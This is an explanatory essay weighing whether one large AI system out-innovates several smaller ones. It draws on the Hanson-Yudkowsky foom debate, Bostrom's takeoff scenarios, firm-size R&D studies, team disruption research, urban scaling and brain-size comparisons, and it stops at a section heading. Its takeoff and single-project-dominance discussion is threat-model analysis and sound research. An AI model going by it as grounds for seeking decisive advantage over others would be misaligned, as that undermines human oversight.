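# Does a larger AI innovate disproportionately faster? The evidence from firms, brains and current AI systems

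## What does it mean for innovation to grow faster than size?

People who forecast AI progress disagree about how an AI system's rate of innovation depends on its size, meaning the total resources it uses for research (chips, electricity, running time and money). Suppose one AI system has resources N, and k smaller systems have N/k each. Forecasters disagree about which would make more discoveries in a year, the large system or the smaller ones combined.

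If one large system innovates more than several small systems with the same total resources, innovation grows faster than size, and a project with a lead in resources will have an even larger lead in results. If the small systems innovate more, the rest of the world has an advantage over any single project that matches its total resources. This matters most for AI research, because an AI can use its discoveries there to become a better researcher.

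### The size exponent

The simplest way to write the relation down is a power law:

R = cN^α

R is the rate of innovation, say the number of useful new findings per year, and N is the size. The constant c only sets the units. The disagreement is about α, the size exponent. The relation is linear when α = 1, so doubling the size doubles the rate of innovation. It is superlinear when α is above 1. With α = 1.2, for example, a system ten times the size innovates about 16 times as fast. The relation is sublinear when α is below 1, and with α = 0.8 the larger system innovates only 6.3 times as fast.

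A bigger system beats any one smaller system in all of these cases. What α decides is whether it beats k of them together. Each small system innovates at the rate c(N/k)^α. If no two of them ever find the same thing, their combined rate is k times that, which comes to cN^α × k^(1−α). Dividing the single system's rate by this total gives

k^(α−1)

Both c and N cancel, so the ratio depends only on the number of pieces, k, and the exponent, α. With k = 10 and α = 1.2, the ratio is 1.58, so the single system makes 58 per cent more discoveries than the ten smaller systems combined. With α = 0.8, the ratio is 0.63, so the single system makes 37 per cent fewer.

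This result depends heavily on the condition that no two systems ever find the same thing. Ten separate laboratories that read the same literature will see the same promising next step, and several will take it. If u is the fraction of the small systems' combined findings that are distinct, the ratio becomes k^(α−1)/u. For a ten-way split at α = 0.8, the ratio rises from 0.63 to 1.26 if half of the small systems' findings are repeats (u = 0.5). The single system then leads by 26 per cent, although its own returns are still sublinear. The break-even point is u = 0.63, below which the small systems lose more to duplication than the large one loses to its sublinear returns.

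The large system duplicates work too, because its own researchers or copies repeat one another. If R counts only distinct findings, α already includes that duplication, and u should cover only the overlap between separate systems. A study that counts each organisation's findings on their own can therefore estimate α and still leave u unknown, in which case a sublinear result does not settle whether the large system or the separate smaller ones produce more distinct findings. u presumably falls as k rises, since a hundred independent groups have more chances to duplicate each other's findings than two do.

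### Where the question comes from

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom". The posts are collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and intended such tools to help people build better ones faster. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson argued that tools need thousands of small insights,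 which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so he did not think a few missing insights explained Engelbart's failure. His argument suggests that a small team of AI minds, or a single one, would face the same limit.

Yudkowsky focused on the kind of mind doing the work. He argued that writing and science improved human thinking without redesigning the brain, and that advice to test ideas by experiment would be wasted on chimpanzees. An AI that could redesign its own thinking would change what had stayed fixed throughout human history. Hanson replied, in a June 2008 post also included in the book, that Yudkowsky was relying on a new and untested theory, while Hanson's own estimates used long-established social science about innovation. He guessed that industry, for example, had to wait until the economy was large enough to support networks of specialists.

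Much of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasted months or years. For comparing large and small projects, it is precise enough to call any takeoff of months or less fast. Bostrom also asked whether one project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. He connected this to speed because, according to KatjaGrace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary for an online reading group, a faster takeoff leaves a wider gap between the leader and whoever comes second. Some writers use terms that combine speed and concentration. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* defines a "hard" takeoff as one in which a single computer or set of computers rapidly becomes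 superintelligent on its own, and a "soft" takeoff as a continuous change spread across society. A fast takeoff doesn't have to be concentrated, though, because AI could improve very fast in many places at once.

Two analogies have shaped most people's intuitions about α, and one comes from brains. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* puts human brains at about four times the size of chimpanzees', although it credits most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. Humans went on to build telescopes and computer chips, and a larger population of chimpanzees would not have done so. If AI systems resemble brains in this respect, α is well above 1, and a project that puts all its resources into one mind could make discoveries that ten lesser minds would never reach together.

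The other analogy is with firms. A large company has more researchers and equipment than a startup, but it also has approval committees and old products to protect. According to Tomasik, startups exist partly because they have less institutional baggage and legacy software, which lets them innovate faster than big companies. Studies of corporate research have often found that firms produce fewer innovations per unit of spending as they grow. If AI systems resemble firms, α is below 1, and ten small projects will out-innovate one large project unless they duplicate too much of each other's work.

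### More copies, faster thinking or a more capable mind

The analogies conflict less than they appear to, because resources can be used in different ways. An AI developer with ten times the chips could run ten times as many copies of the same model, or run the same number of copies faster, if the hardware and software allow it. It could also use the chips to train and run a more capable model that solves problems the old one could not. Bostrom's book names the extreme form of each. A "collective superintelligence" consists of many smaller intellects, a "speed superintelligence" does what a human mind does but much faster, and a "quality superintelligence" can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, adds that the collective kind does best on tasks that break into parts, and that either adding members or organising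 them better can improve it.

Firms are evidence about the effect of adding copies of an AI, because a company that doubles its research staff hires more people of roughly the same ability and then has to coordinate them. Comparing the brains of one ape and one human is evidence about the effect of making a single mind more capable. It would be consistent for α to be 0.8 when resources go into more copies and 1.2 when they go into greater capability.

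Neither analogy has much to do with speed. If a researcher only thinks, output should grow almost in proportion to speed, since someone who thinks ten times as fast does ten years of work in one. Speed also shortens a long chain of reasoning in which each step needs the previous result, which adding copies cannot do. But a fast thinker still has to wait for experiments to finish. Yudkowsky notes that humans are the dominant species without having the fastest neurons, and he expects smaller returns from speed than from better algorithms.

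Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the benchmark economic model of research adds all effort into a single quantity, so enough weak researchers always equal one strong one. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. His own model separates efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Raising efficiency is like adding more automated researchers. It doesn't help with the tasks those researchers can't do, and these eventually slow the rest of the research.

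The Radford example is an intuition that no one has tested. Students also learn, so a large enough group might succeed after enough years because one of them becomes as good as Radford. Still, if the intuition is right for even part of research, a single α cannot describe every way of using N, and anyone estimating α has to say what the extra resources were used for.

### Size at one moment and difficulty over time

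The size exponent compares systems of different sizes in the same year, working from the same state of knowledge. Separately, ideas get harder to find over time, because each discovery can happen only once and researchers tend to make the easy ones early. Tadepalli's examples from AI are removing duplicated text from web training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Both brought large gains for modest effort, and no laboratory, large or small, can get those gains again.

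Mixing up the two effects leads to wrong conclusions. Suppose a company triples its research staff over twenty years and its output of new products stays flat. That does not show that α is zero, because the researchers at the end may have faced much harder problems than those at the start. Growth economists use separate parameters, λ for crowding among researchers at one moment and β for the rising difficulty of ideas.

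Even at one moment, a constant α cannot hold for every size. Under the formula, a large enough N can produce any rate of innovation. The research institute Epoch AI objects to the same feature of conventional growth models in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Its example is a team trying to raise productivity at a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team with today's tools, productivity will not double in ten minutes, because someone has to identify each improvement and then carry it out, and some of that work cannot start until other work has finished. So R = cN^α is at best an approximation over a limited range of sizes, and a value of α measured on tenfold differences in size may be badly wrong for thousandfold ones.

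### The partition argument

There is an argument that a large system should never do worse than several small ones with the same total resources, because its owner can choose whether to split it. If ten independent systems of size N/10 out-innovate one system of size N, the owner of the large system can divide the hardware into ten parts, run each as an independent project, and get the same results. The owner can also merge any parts that would do better together.

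The argument gives a lower bound on the large system's performance but no reason to expect superlinear returns. In the notation above, a large system that can split itself produces at least u times what k separate small ones produce, counting repeats. If u = 1, this implies an exponent of at least 1. But if the parts duplicate each other's work just as separate systems would, an exponent of 0.8 remains possible for a ten-way split as long as u is no higher than 0.63.

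*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper on how AI could change firms, gives an example in which twelve programmers produce 59.5 units of output as two firms of six, but 57.2 as a single firm of twelve. Output falls because, past a certain size, the friction of coordinating outweighs the gains from dividing up the work. By the partition argument, the owner of the merged firm could recover the lost 4 per cent by splitting it into two divisions of six that work independently. The paper's model doesn't include this option, because it treats each firm as one team.

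Real owners do have this option, but it is hard to use because the argument relies on two hidden assumptions. First, the owner must be able to give up control. Headquarters would have to fund a division for years without imposing common tools or cancelling the project that threatens an existing product, and an owner who keeps the power to interfere cannot easily promise never to use it. Second, the parts must have the same incentives inside the large system as outside it. A founder who owns a third of a startup gains from its success in a way that the head of a division usually does not. Imas and colleagues list private career concerns, limited attention and knowledge that people cannot fully put into words among the reasons human organisations run into decreasing returns. They suggest that copies of one AI model might avoid these frictions, since the copies can hand over their complete working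 state and pursue a common objective, but they treat whether this happens in practice as an empirical question.

Ten AI divisions that run the same model may be less independent than ten rival laboratories that trained different ones. They may all try the same approach and miss the same alternative, which would lower u inside the large system. But a single owner can raise u by giving each division a different problem, while rivals who keep their plans secret cannot divide up problems this way. The system must then put its findings to use. Tomasik imagines a self-improving AI that creates its own "virtual startups" to test radical changes, and notes that it might still take a while to prove the new designs and move the old systems over to them.

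If large organisations produce fewer innovations per dollar than small ones, then either something prevents a large organisation from working like several small ones, or the count of small organisations' innovations includes many duplicates.

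## Do larger firms, teams and cities innovate more per person?

Since at least the 1960s, economists have repeatedly found that large firms spend about the same share of their sales on research and development (R&D) as small firms do, but get fewer patents and new products for each dollar of R&D. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, note that economists had widely taken this to mean that size gives no advantage in research. If so, it is odd that large firms don't cut back on R&D.

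### Research budgets and what they bring

Most of these studies report an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by one per cent. This is the exponent α in a power law. If a one per cent larger research budget goes with 0.6 per cent more patents, α for patents is 0.6.

Bound, Cummins and colleagues (1982), in *Who Does R&D and Who Patents?*, examined about 2,600 American manufacturers in 1976. Among those that reported R&D, spending on it rose almost in proportion to sales, with an elasticity of 0.965. Patents rose more slowly than R&D spending. Most of the companies applied for no patents that year and many others applied for only a few, so the researchers preferred a statistical model designed for counts. It put the elasticity of patents with respect to R&D at 0.55 for a company spending $100,000 a year on R&D and 0.66 for one spending $1 billion. At an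 elasticity of 0.6, a company with ten times the R&D budget applies for about four times as many patents.

The authors rightly called this conclusion "highly tentative". On the same data, an ordinary regression gave an elasticity that rose from zero for small R&D budgets to well above one for the largest, while another count model gave one that fell from 1 at $4 million to a half at $1 billion. The authors then split the sample at $2 million of R&D. Patents rose much more slowly than spending below $2 million, nearly in proportion to it between $2 million and about $100 million, and more slowly again above that. So a single α describes these companies badly, and much of the small firms' advantage comes from firms with very small research programmes.

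Later studies that used other measures mostly agree. Clancy and Dyèvre review several in *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation*. Lerner counted new financial products and services reported in *Wall Street Journal* stories and found that the number rose less than proportionally with an institution's assets. Acs and Audretsch used a database of new products from 100 trade and engineering journals and found fewer innovations per employee at large firms, although large firms did better in some industries. Argente and colleagues used shop checkout data from 2006 to 2015 and found that the largest firms introduced new products at about half the rate of the smallest, relative to the number they already sold. The gap grew to over 80 per cent when the researchers gave more weight to new features that buyers paid more for.

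The drop looks steepest per employee. *Product Innovations by Young and Small Firms Report* (2019), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, gives 0.88 products per employee for a firm of 15 people and 0.021 for a firm of 1,000. That is about 13 products for the small firm and 21 for the large one, which has 67 times as many staff. But headcount is a poor measure of research effort, because most of a large manufacturer's staff make, sell or deliver things.

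Large firms' innovations also tend to be less novel. *Growth Through Heterogeneous Innovations* (Akcigit and Kerr, 2018) separates research that improves a firm's existing products from research aimed at new product lines, and finds that the search for new lines grows less with firm size. The abstract of the published version describes the difference as moderate, with innovation on existing products scaling "moderately faster" with firm size. Patent citations are consistent with this finding. Among firms that filed a single patent in 1995, 9 per cent of citations to recent patents went to the firm's own work, compared with nearly a third among firms that filed more than 100. A firm with many patents will cite itself more often by chance, but Akcigit and Kerr calculated that this effect was too small to explain the gap. They also infer from citations that entrants and small firms produce relatively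 large spillovers, the benefits that others get from a discovery without paying for it.

### Why a large firm would fund weaker projects

Cohen and Klepper explained the puzzle with cost spreading. A firm mostly profits from an innovation by using it on its own output, so the same innovation is worth more to a firm that sells more. A large firm will therefore pay for projects that a small firm would rightly turn down.

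A second review, *Big firms have different incentives* by Clancy and Dyèvre, gives the example of a new process that saves one dollar per car. A company that expects to sell 10,000 cars should pay up to $10,000 to develop it, and a company that expects to sell a million should pay up to $1 million. Now suppose three such processes are possible, costing $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000 to develop.

| | Company selling 10,000 cars | Company selling 1,000,000 cars |
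|---|---|---|
| Projects worth funding | 1 | 3 |
| Research spending | $5,000 | $555,000 |
| Spending per innovation | $5,000 | $185,000 |
| Savings per research dollar | $2.00 | $5.41 |

The large company sells 100 times as many cars and spends 111 times as much on research, so its research budget is roughly proportional to its size. It pays 37 times as much per innovation. By that measure its laboratory looks very unproductive, yet each research dollar earns it more than twice what the small company gets. The large company has worked further down the list of projects, so each innovation costs it more even if its researchers are exactly as good as the small company's.

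The example also shows that a count of innovations can include the same discovery many times. A hundred separate companies selling 10,000 cars each would all fund the $5,000 project. A survey would count 100 innovations at these companies and three different ones at the large company, even though the hundred companies all found the same thing. Real companies make different products and face different problems, so their innovations overlap far less than this, but studies of firm size do not measure the overlap.

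Cost spreading depends on a firm being unable to sell its ideas easily. If the small company could license its process to every car maker in the world, it would have the same reason to fund the $500,000 project. A companion paper, *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996), argues that better production processes are harder to sell separately than new products and lead to less growth. The value of a better process therefore depends more on how much the firm already makes, which should push large firms towards process research. Clancy and Dyèvre cite patent texts and an older survey of R&D as evidence that large firms do lean towards process research.

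AI developers are in a similar position. A method that cuts the computing needed to run a model by one per cent is worth more to a developer that runs a million copies than to one that runs a thousand. The larger developer could rationally work on many small improvements that its smaller rival ignores, which would make its innovations per dollar look low.

### The contrary finding

*Reconciling the Firm Size and Innovation Puzzle*, by the business strategy researchers Anne Marie Knott and Carl Vieregger, finds that both R&D spending and R&D productivity rise with firm size, contrary to the view that large firms are less productive. It measures productivity by Knott's research quotient (RQ) instead of by counts of patents and products. RQ is the percentage by which a company's revenue rises when its R&D spending rises by one per cent, and Knott calculates it from financial accounts alone.

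Knott and Vieregger also tested a rival explanation, using a federal survey of more than 2,000 firms with R&D. *Crest Whitestrips and the myth about big company innovation* (Greenbaum, 2019), an article from Knott's university, reports that small firms did more development, product innovation and radical innovation, as the usual theories predict. But Knott and Vieregger found no evidence that these kinds of R&D made small firms more productive, or that any of them worked less well in larger firms.

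The title refers to tooth-whitening strips that Procter & Gamble launched in 2001 and that grew into a $250-million-a-year business. The company already had a trusted brand, a sales force and shelf space in shops, which all raised the revenue from the invention. Because RQ depends on revenue, it is a weak measure for comparing rates of discovery. If a startup had invented the same strips, the discovery would have been the same size, but the revenue would probably have been much smaller. RQ resembles the bottom row of the table above, and patents per dollar resemble the row before it. Under cost spreading, the two should move in opposite directions as a firm grows. Knott and Vieregger may therefore be right about revenue without contradicting the older studies about discoveries.

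Both measures matter for AI. The size exponent concerns findings, so patents and new products are closer to it. But for a project meant to outgrow its rivals, the value it gets from its findings also matters, and large firms appear to do better on that measure.

### How good is the evidence?

Patents miss inventions at both small and large firms, and nobody has shown which error is bigger. Mezzanotti and Simcoe, whose work Clancy and Dyèvre describe, used a survey of more than 40,000 American firms. Patents were somewhat or very important to 69 per cent of firms with over $1 billion in sales, but to only 24 per cent of firms with less than $10 million. Small firms therefore leave more of their inventions unpatented, so their lead in inventions per dollar would be wider than their lead in patents per dollar. Large firms, however, do more process research, which firms often keep secret. In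 a 1994 survey of about 1,500 manufacturing laboratories, respondents thought patents were an effective way to profit from 35 per cent of product innovations but only 23 per cent of process innovations.

The measure of research effort may be worse. A small company without a laboratory may have an engineer who improves the product on Friday afternoons, and none of that time appears in its accounts as R&D. The economist Gerald Marschke and his co-authors avoided this problem by counting inventors. In both the drug and semiconductor industries, patents per R&D dollar fell as firms grew, as usual, but patents per inventor did not follow the same pattern. *Research Scientist Productivity and Firm Size*, a related study of the two industries, found that inventors at larger firms were more productive, even after adjusting for experience and education.

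This is a serious problem for the classic finding, at least in two industries that patent heavily. If researchers in large firms produce as much as those in small firms, or more, something else must explain large firms' lower output per dollar. Small firms may under-report their spending, but Clancy and Dyèvre know of no study that documents this, and one study of Chinese firms found no significant link between size and misreporting. Large firms may also pay more for the same work.

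Akcigit and Goldschlag matched inventors who had moved to large established firms with similar inventors who had moved to young ones. After the move, those at large firms produced 6 per cent fewer patent applications and earned 13 per cent more. That implies about 17 per cent fewer applications per dollar of pay, and higher pay accounts for more of the difference than lower output does. The comparison mixes age with size, because the young firms were at most five years old, while the established ones were over 21 years old and had more than 1,000 employees. The result also conflicts with the finding that inventors in drugs and chips do better in larger firms, which may be because industries differ.

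Bound and colleagues' sample also leaves out startups that failed early. It came mainly from companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so it includes some that later went bankrupt but none that closed before filing a report. If ten startups each spend $1 million, and nine close with no patents while the tenth obtains five, the survivor's record shows five patents per million dollars, but the group produced only half a patent per million. A comparison of ten small projects with one large one has to include the spending of all ten.

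Reviews that find a positive effect of size can wrongly suggest that larger firms innovate more per person. *Firm Size and Innovative Performance* (Bachmann and Kataishi, 2025) combined 655 estimates from 95 studies. About 77 per cent of the estimates were positive, and the average partial correlation between size and innovation was 0.13 in the preferred model, with a standard error of 0.07. But most of the studies measured a firm's total innovation, or whether it innovated at all, so a positive correlation shows only that α is above zero, not that it is above one. The effect was also weaker in studies that measured new products or the sales from them than in studies that measured R&D budgets or patents. This fits the view that large firms put more into research without getting proportionally more out.

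There is fairly good evidence that α is below one for patents and new products per dollar, but poor evidence that researchers become less able in a large organisation.

### What might hold large firms back

Common explanations for whatever disadvantage large firms really have include communication and incentives. A group of 10 people contains 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a group of 100 contains 4,950, so large firms add managers and approval steps to limit the number of conversations, which slows decisions. Employees also usually have weaker incentives than founders.

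The third explanation, which has the most direct evidence, is that large firms have existing products to protect. A company that sells the leading product loses some of those sales if it invents a better one, so it has less to gain from the invention than a newcomer does. Economists call this the replacement effect. Clancy and Dyèvre suggest that it made Google slow to invest in chatbots, which threatened the advertising revenue from its search engine. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma studied the effect in the drug industry, where large companies often buy experimental drugs from startups. When a purchased drug overlapped with one of the buyer's own, the buyer was more likely to stop developing it immediately. In such cases, the large firm reduces total innovation because doing so is profitable.

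The replacement effect comes from the owner's business, so a company that owns a very capable AI could still shelve a discovery that would hurt its sales. Communication and incentive costs depend on the workers, and copies of an AI may or may not avoid them.

Tomasik uses startups as an argument against a fast takeoff by a single system. Startups keep entering established industries and sometimes win. If innovation grew faster than size, the largest company in each industry should pull further ahead every year, and a new company with a hundredth of the resources should have no chance. Tomasik blames baggage for slowing large companies, and a self-improving AI might accumulate the same kind.

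The argument gives some reason to doubt that size always wins, but it proves less than it seems to. A startup can beat an incumbent because the incumbent chose to protect an old product, and that choice is little evidence of what the incumbent could have done. Startups also benefit from published science and from employees whom larger firms trained. A startup might do much worse if its large rival kept everything secret. Because so many startups try, a few will succeed even if the average startup uses its money badly. These successes support the view that many independent attempts are valuable, but they don't show that small organisations are more efficient.

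### Small teams and large teams

A large firm's disadvantages could come from owning many products or from having many people work together. Studies of research teams help separate these two causes, because a team of scientists has no old product to protect. The best known is *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019) by Wu, Wang and Evans, who examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014.

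Their measure of disruption uses citations. When later papers cite a study but ignore the earlier work that it built on, the study seems to have started something new. When they cite the study together with its predecessors, it seems to have developed an existing line. Let a be the number of later papers that cite only the study, b the number that cite both it and its references, and c the number that cite only the references. The score is

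D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

It runs from 1 for the most disruptive work to −1 for work that purely develops what came before.

Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent for disruption. Teams of ten were about 50 per cent more likely to produce a highly cited paper, but very unlikely to produce a highly disruptive one. Choice of topic explained only a small part of the decline in disruption. Most of the decline appeared when the same person moved between smaller and larger teams, so it is not just due to unusual people preferring to work alone.

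If each member of a ten-person team gave a paper as much time as a solo author does, ten people working alone would produce nearly seven times as many highly cited papers as the team. Team members usually split their time across several papers, so the real difference must be smaller. D is also a flawed measure, because a paper with a long reference list gives later authors more chances to cite one of its references alongside it, which lowers D even if the paper was just as original. If large teams write longer reference lists, part of the trend is an artefact.

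Small teams also cannot do some kinds of work. No solo author could have built the detectors that found gravitational waves, and a per-person comparison does not account for discoveries that need a minimum number of people. The study is better evidence about what large and small teams tend to work on than about how much each could discover.

### Why cities seem to do the opposite

Innovation per person appears to fall with size in firms and teams, but it rises in cities. Goff's *Urban Scaling* reviews the research on cities, which began with a 2007 paper by the physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues. They compared American metropolitan areas and found that the number of new patents in 2001 was proportional to population raised to the power of 1.27, so a city with twice the people has about 2.4 times the patents. Economic output increased less steeply with population, with exponents of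 about 1.13 to 1.26 in China, Germany and the European Union.

Bettencourt proposed an explanation in 2013. He assumed that a city's output is proportional to the number of interactions between its residents. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of population, N². People meet by moving through streets and other networks, though, and in his model these grow with N^(5/6), since residents of a large city share them more intensively. Dividing the first by the second gives

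N² / N^(5/6) = N^(7/6)

so output should rise with an exponent of about 1.17. Each person in a larger city meets more people, and some of those meetings lead to new ideas. Congestion and transport costs eventually outgrow the benefits, which limits the size of cities. Phone records give the theory some support, since total calling in both Portugal and the United Kingdom rose with the 1.10 power of city size. That is weaker than the theory predicts, and patents in the 2007 data rose faster than it predicts.

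In the 2007 paper, private R&D employment rose with the 1.34 power of city population, faster than patents, which rose with the 1.27 power. Large cities therefore had more patents per resident because more of their residents worked in R&D, and patents per R&D worker were, if anything, slightly lower. Dividing the exponents (1.27/1.34) implies that patents rose with about the 0.95 power of the number of R&D workers, which is close to linear. This estimate is rough because the two exponents come from separate regressions on different years, but it gives little sign that a larger city makes each R&D worker more inventive.

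Critics have also questioned the exponents. Arcaute and colleagues found that the relation between patents per person and city size in England and Wales depended on where they drew city boundaries. Cottineau and colleagues tried about 5,000 definitions of French cities and found that total road area grew faster than population under some definitions and slower under others. Leitão and colleagues argued that the usual regression assumes a pattern of errors that real data rarely follow. When they applied several alternative models, patents in the United Kingdom and across the wealthy countries of the OECD rose roughly in line with population.

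Even a reliable exponent would not show that size causes invention, because productive people move to large cities. Combes and colleagues found that wages in France rose by about 0.05 per cent for each one per cent rise in density. The estimate fell to 0.02 per cent after they corrected for this sorting and other biases. Comparing cities in one year also may not show what happens as one city grows. Keuschnigg found that average wages in Sweden were 9.4 per cent higher in labour markets twice as large, but that population growth did not predict wage growth outside the largest markets. The evidence is mixed, because a 2026 study of American metropolitan areas by Marquis and Barthelemy, which had not been peer-reviewed when Goff wrote, found stronger wage growth over time than the comparison between cities implies.

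### How much would be lost without large cities?

In *Are Big Cities Important for Economic Growth?* (2025), Turner and Weil found, as Bettencourt did, that patents rise more than proportionally with a city's population, but their relation is steeper. Across 275 metropolitan areas, patents rose with the 1.41 power of population in 2010, compared with 1.35 in 1950 and 1.11 in 1900. The 27 largest areas held 47 per cent of the population and produced 65 per cent of the patents.

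Turner and Weil then imagined that, since 1900, no city had been able to benefit from having more than one million people. In effect, they split each larger city into several cities of a million, with the same education and the same share of researchers. Workers in the split cities become somewhat less productive, and inventors produce fewer inventions, which slows technological progress for the whole country year after year. Turner and Weil took the size of both losses from earlier research and did not treat the raw slope of 1.41 as the effect of city size.

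They estimated that American output in 2010 would have been only 8 per cent lower. Most of the skilled people and undiscovered ideas would still have existed, just in smaller cities. The result depends on the estimates they borrowed, and on a model in which new technology spreads across the country no matter where someone invents it. If the exponent of 1.41 were entirely causal, then by the formula k^(α−1), splitting a city of ten million into ten would cut its patents by about 61 per cent. The estimated loss in output is much smaller, which is a reason not to treat a steep slope across cities as the benefit of putting resources together.

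### Hanson's city argument

Hanson used cities to argue about AI in a different way in "Is the City-ularity Near?", a 2010 post on his blog Overcoming Bias that also appears in the volume of his debate with Yudkowsky. He began with the price of land around New York, which one analysis put at $5.5 trillion in 2002. The land is valuable mainly because of how the city is organised, since people pay to be near others they expect to deal with. But nobody understands in depth how that organisation works, and much of it dates from the age of horses and typewriters.

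Hanson then imagined very clever people discovering a deep mathematical theory of cities. They design a far better city, everyone moves there, and each improvement makes the next one more valuable. The designers earn trillions, use the money to find better theories, and eventually rule the world. Hanson thought no one would take this story seriously, because a city works well when it gets a great many details right, and no single insight supplies them all. He believed that minds are similar, with parts that depend on one another in complicated ways, so he expected both minds and cities to improve gradually.

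Readers of the post objected to the analogy because a new city needs millions of tons of material and millions of people willing to move, while a better AI design needs neither. One reader added that cities lack the easy, self-reinforcing copying that makes AI dangerous. One reply was that an AI design is also useless until someone runs it on hardware and many others bring it their problems to solve. The readers' objection seems stronger. Software spreads much faster than people move house, so the slow growth of cities is weak evidence about how fast an AI could grow. Hanson's claim about details does not depend on this, but he mostly asserts it for minds and gives no independent evidence.

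A city is not a single agent in either Hanson's argument or the scaling studies. New York has no owner who decides what its inventors work on. Its firms compete, hire each other's staff and copy each other's ideas, and an inventor whose employer rejects a proposal can take it to another firm nearby. If these exchanges explain part of the high patent rate of large cities, the AI counterpart of a large city is a group of companies that publish their methods and hire each other's researchers. A company that had a tenth of the world's research computers but kept its work secret and learned nothing from others would be more like a small town. If the companies with the other nine-tenths shared their results, they would have the advantage of the city. One large AI could try to copy this arrangement internally, but, as with the divisions of a firm, it would succeed only if its owner really gave up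 control of the parts.

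## Do larger brains think disproportionately better?

Yudkowsky thinks enlarging or improving one mind achieves more than adding minds, partly because the cells of a single brain can work together without putting ideas into words. Even in the densest city, inventors have to do that before anyone else can use their ideas. His best-known evidence is the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

The average human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, roughly three and a half times that of a chimpanzee's, which is a little under 400. The difference in achievement is far larger. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a post from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky observes that nobody thinks of substituting four chimpanzees for one human. In his 2013 report, he argues that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output, because chimpanzees cannot form some concepts at all, such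 as the number thirty-seven.

Taken literally, this claim means that science requires a minimum ability, not that output has a high size exponent. Suppose a human brain is four times the size of a chimpanzee's and output follows R = cN^α. One human then produces as much as 4^α chimpanzees, provided that no two chimpanzees ever find the same thing. That is 16 chimpanzees for α = 2 and 1,024 for α = 5, and for any α some number of chimpanzees is enough. If no number is enough, a chimpanzee's output on these problems must be zero, and the power law doesn't apply.

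Minds below the minimum could even be a burden. Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) imagines two observers arguing about early humans. One cites comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade is worthwhile even with a partner who is worse at everything, and asks why humans would not trade ideas with chimpanzees. The other answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution would be worth.

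For minds above the minimum, Yudkowsky guesses that making researchers' brains four times as large would usually help much more than having four times as many researchers. He also doubts that having ten times as many researchers with brains one-fifth the size would help, even though they would have twice as much brain tissue in total.

The second guess implies a rough minimum for the exponent α. If the small-brained researchers' outputs add up, ten of them produce 10 × (1/5)^α times as much as one full-sized researcher. This is no more than 1 if α is at least log 10 / log 5, or 1.43. But ten researchers repeat some of each other's work. If they find only 6.3 times as many distinct things as one of them would alone, the minimum falls to 1.14. Much of the apparent advantage of large brains could therefore come from avoiding duplicate work. Yudkowsky admits to "considerable handwaving" here,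 and nobody has data on scientists with scaled-down human brains.

### One memory and one goal

Separate laboratories duplicate work when they keep results secret or don't know what the others have done. Someone who works alone avoids most of this duplication. Once she has ruled out an approach, she can use that knowledge in whatever she thinks about next, and she has no reason to hide results from herself. A brain still has some repetition, because people forget things and repeat themselves, and many neurons carry overlapping signals.

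*Hard Takeoff* compares a thousand scientists who have collectively read every paper in a field with one scientist who has read them all. If each of the thousand reads a different thousandth of the papers, only about one pair of papers in a thousand will have been read by the same person. Noticing a connection between any other pair depends on someone mentioning the right detail to the right colleague. The single scientist could notice any of these connections directly, although she would need a memory and a reading speed that no human has.

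Yudkowsky supports the point by noting that a processor split into ten parts with limited communication between them can do no better than the original on any problem, and does considerably worse on many. Like the partition argument, this gives only a lower bound on the undivided system's performance.

Communication within a brain is also limited. Yudkowsky's round figures are 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, so a neuron connects directly to at most one in 100 million of the others. In a larger brain, signals have further to travel, and each neuron connects to a smaller fraction of the others unless it grows more connections. Coordination therefore gets harder as a brain grows, though this is probably a much smaller burden than having to put thoughts into words.

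In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by majority vote. About 5,000 voted on a typical move, and young chess stars coordinated the discussion. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's estimate, the voters had about 10,000 times as many synapses (connections between neurons) as he had. But most of them were not strong players. Kasparov also read the team's online discussion during the game, which Yudkowsky concedes weakens the evidence substantially. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, so pooling many minds did help. But it could not copy its strongest player's skill to every member, as identical AI systems could.

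*Hard Takeoff* also argues that, if dividing a mind were more efficient, evolution would have given humans four chimpanzee heads that argued with each other. A reader of the post replied that evolution had no gradual path to a four-headed ape, so the absence of one proves nothing. The reader added that two arguing hemispheres would have been a much easier step, which preserves some of the argument.

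### Counting neurons

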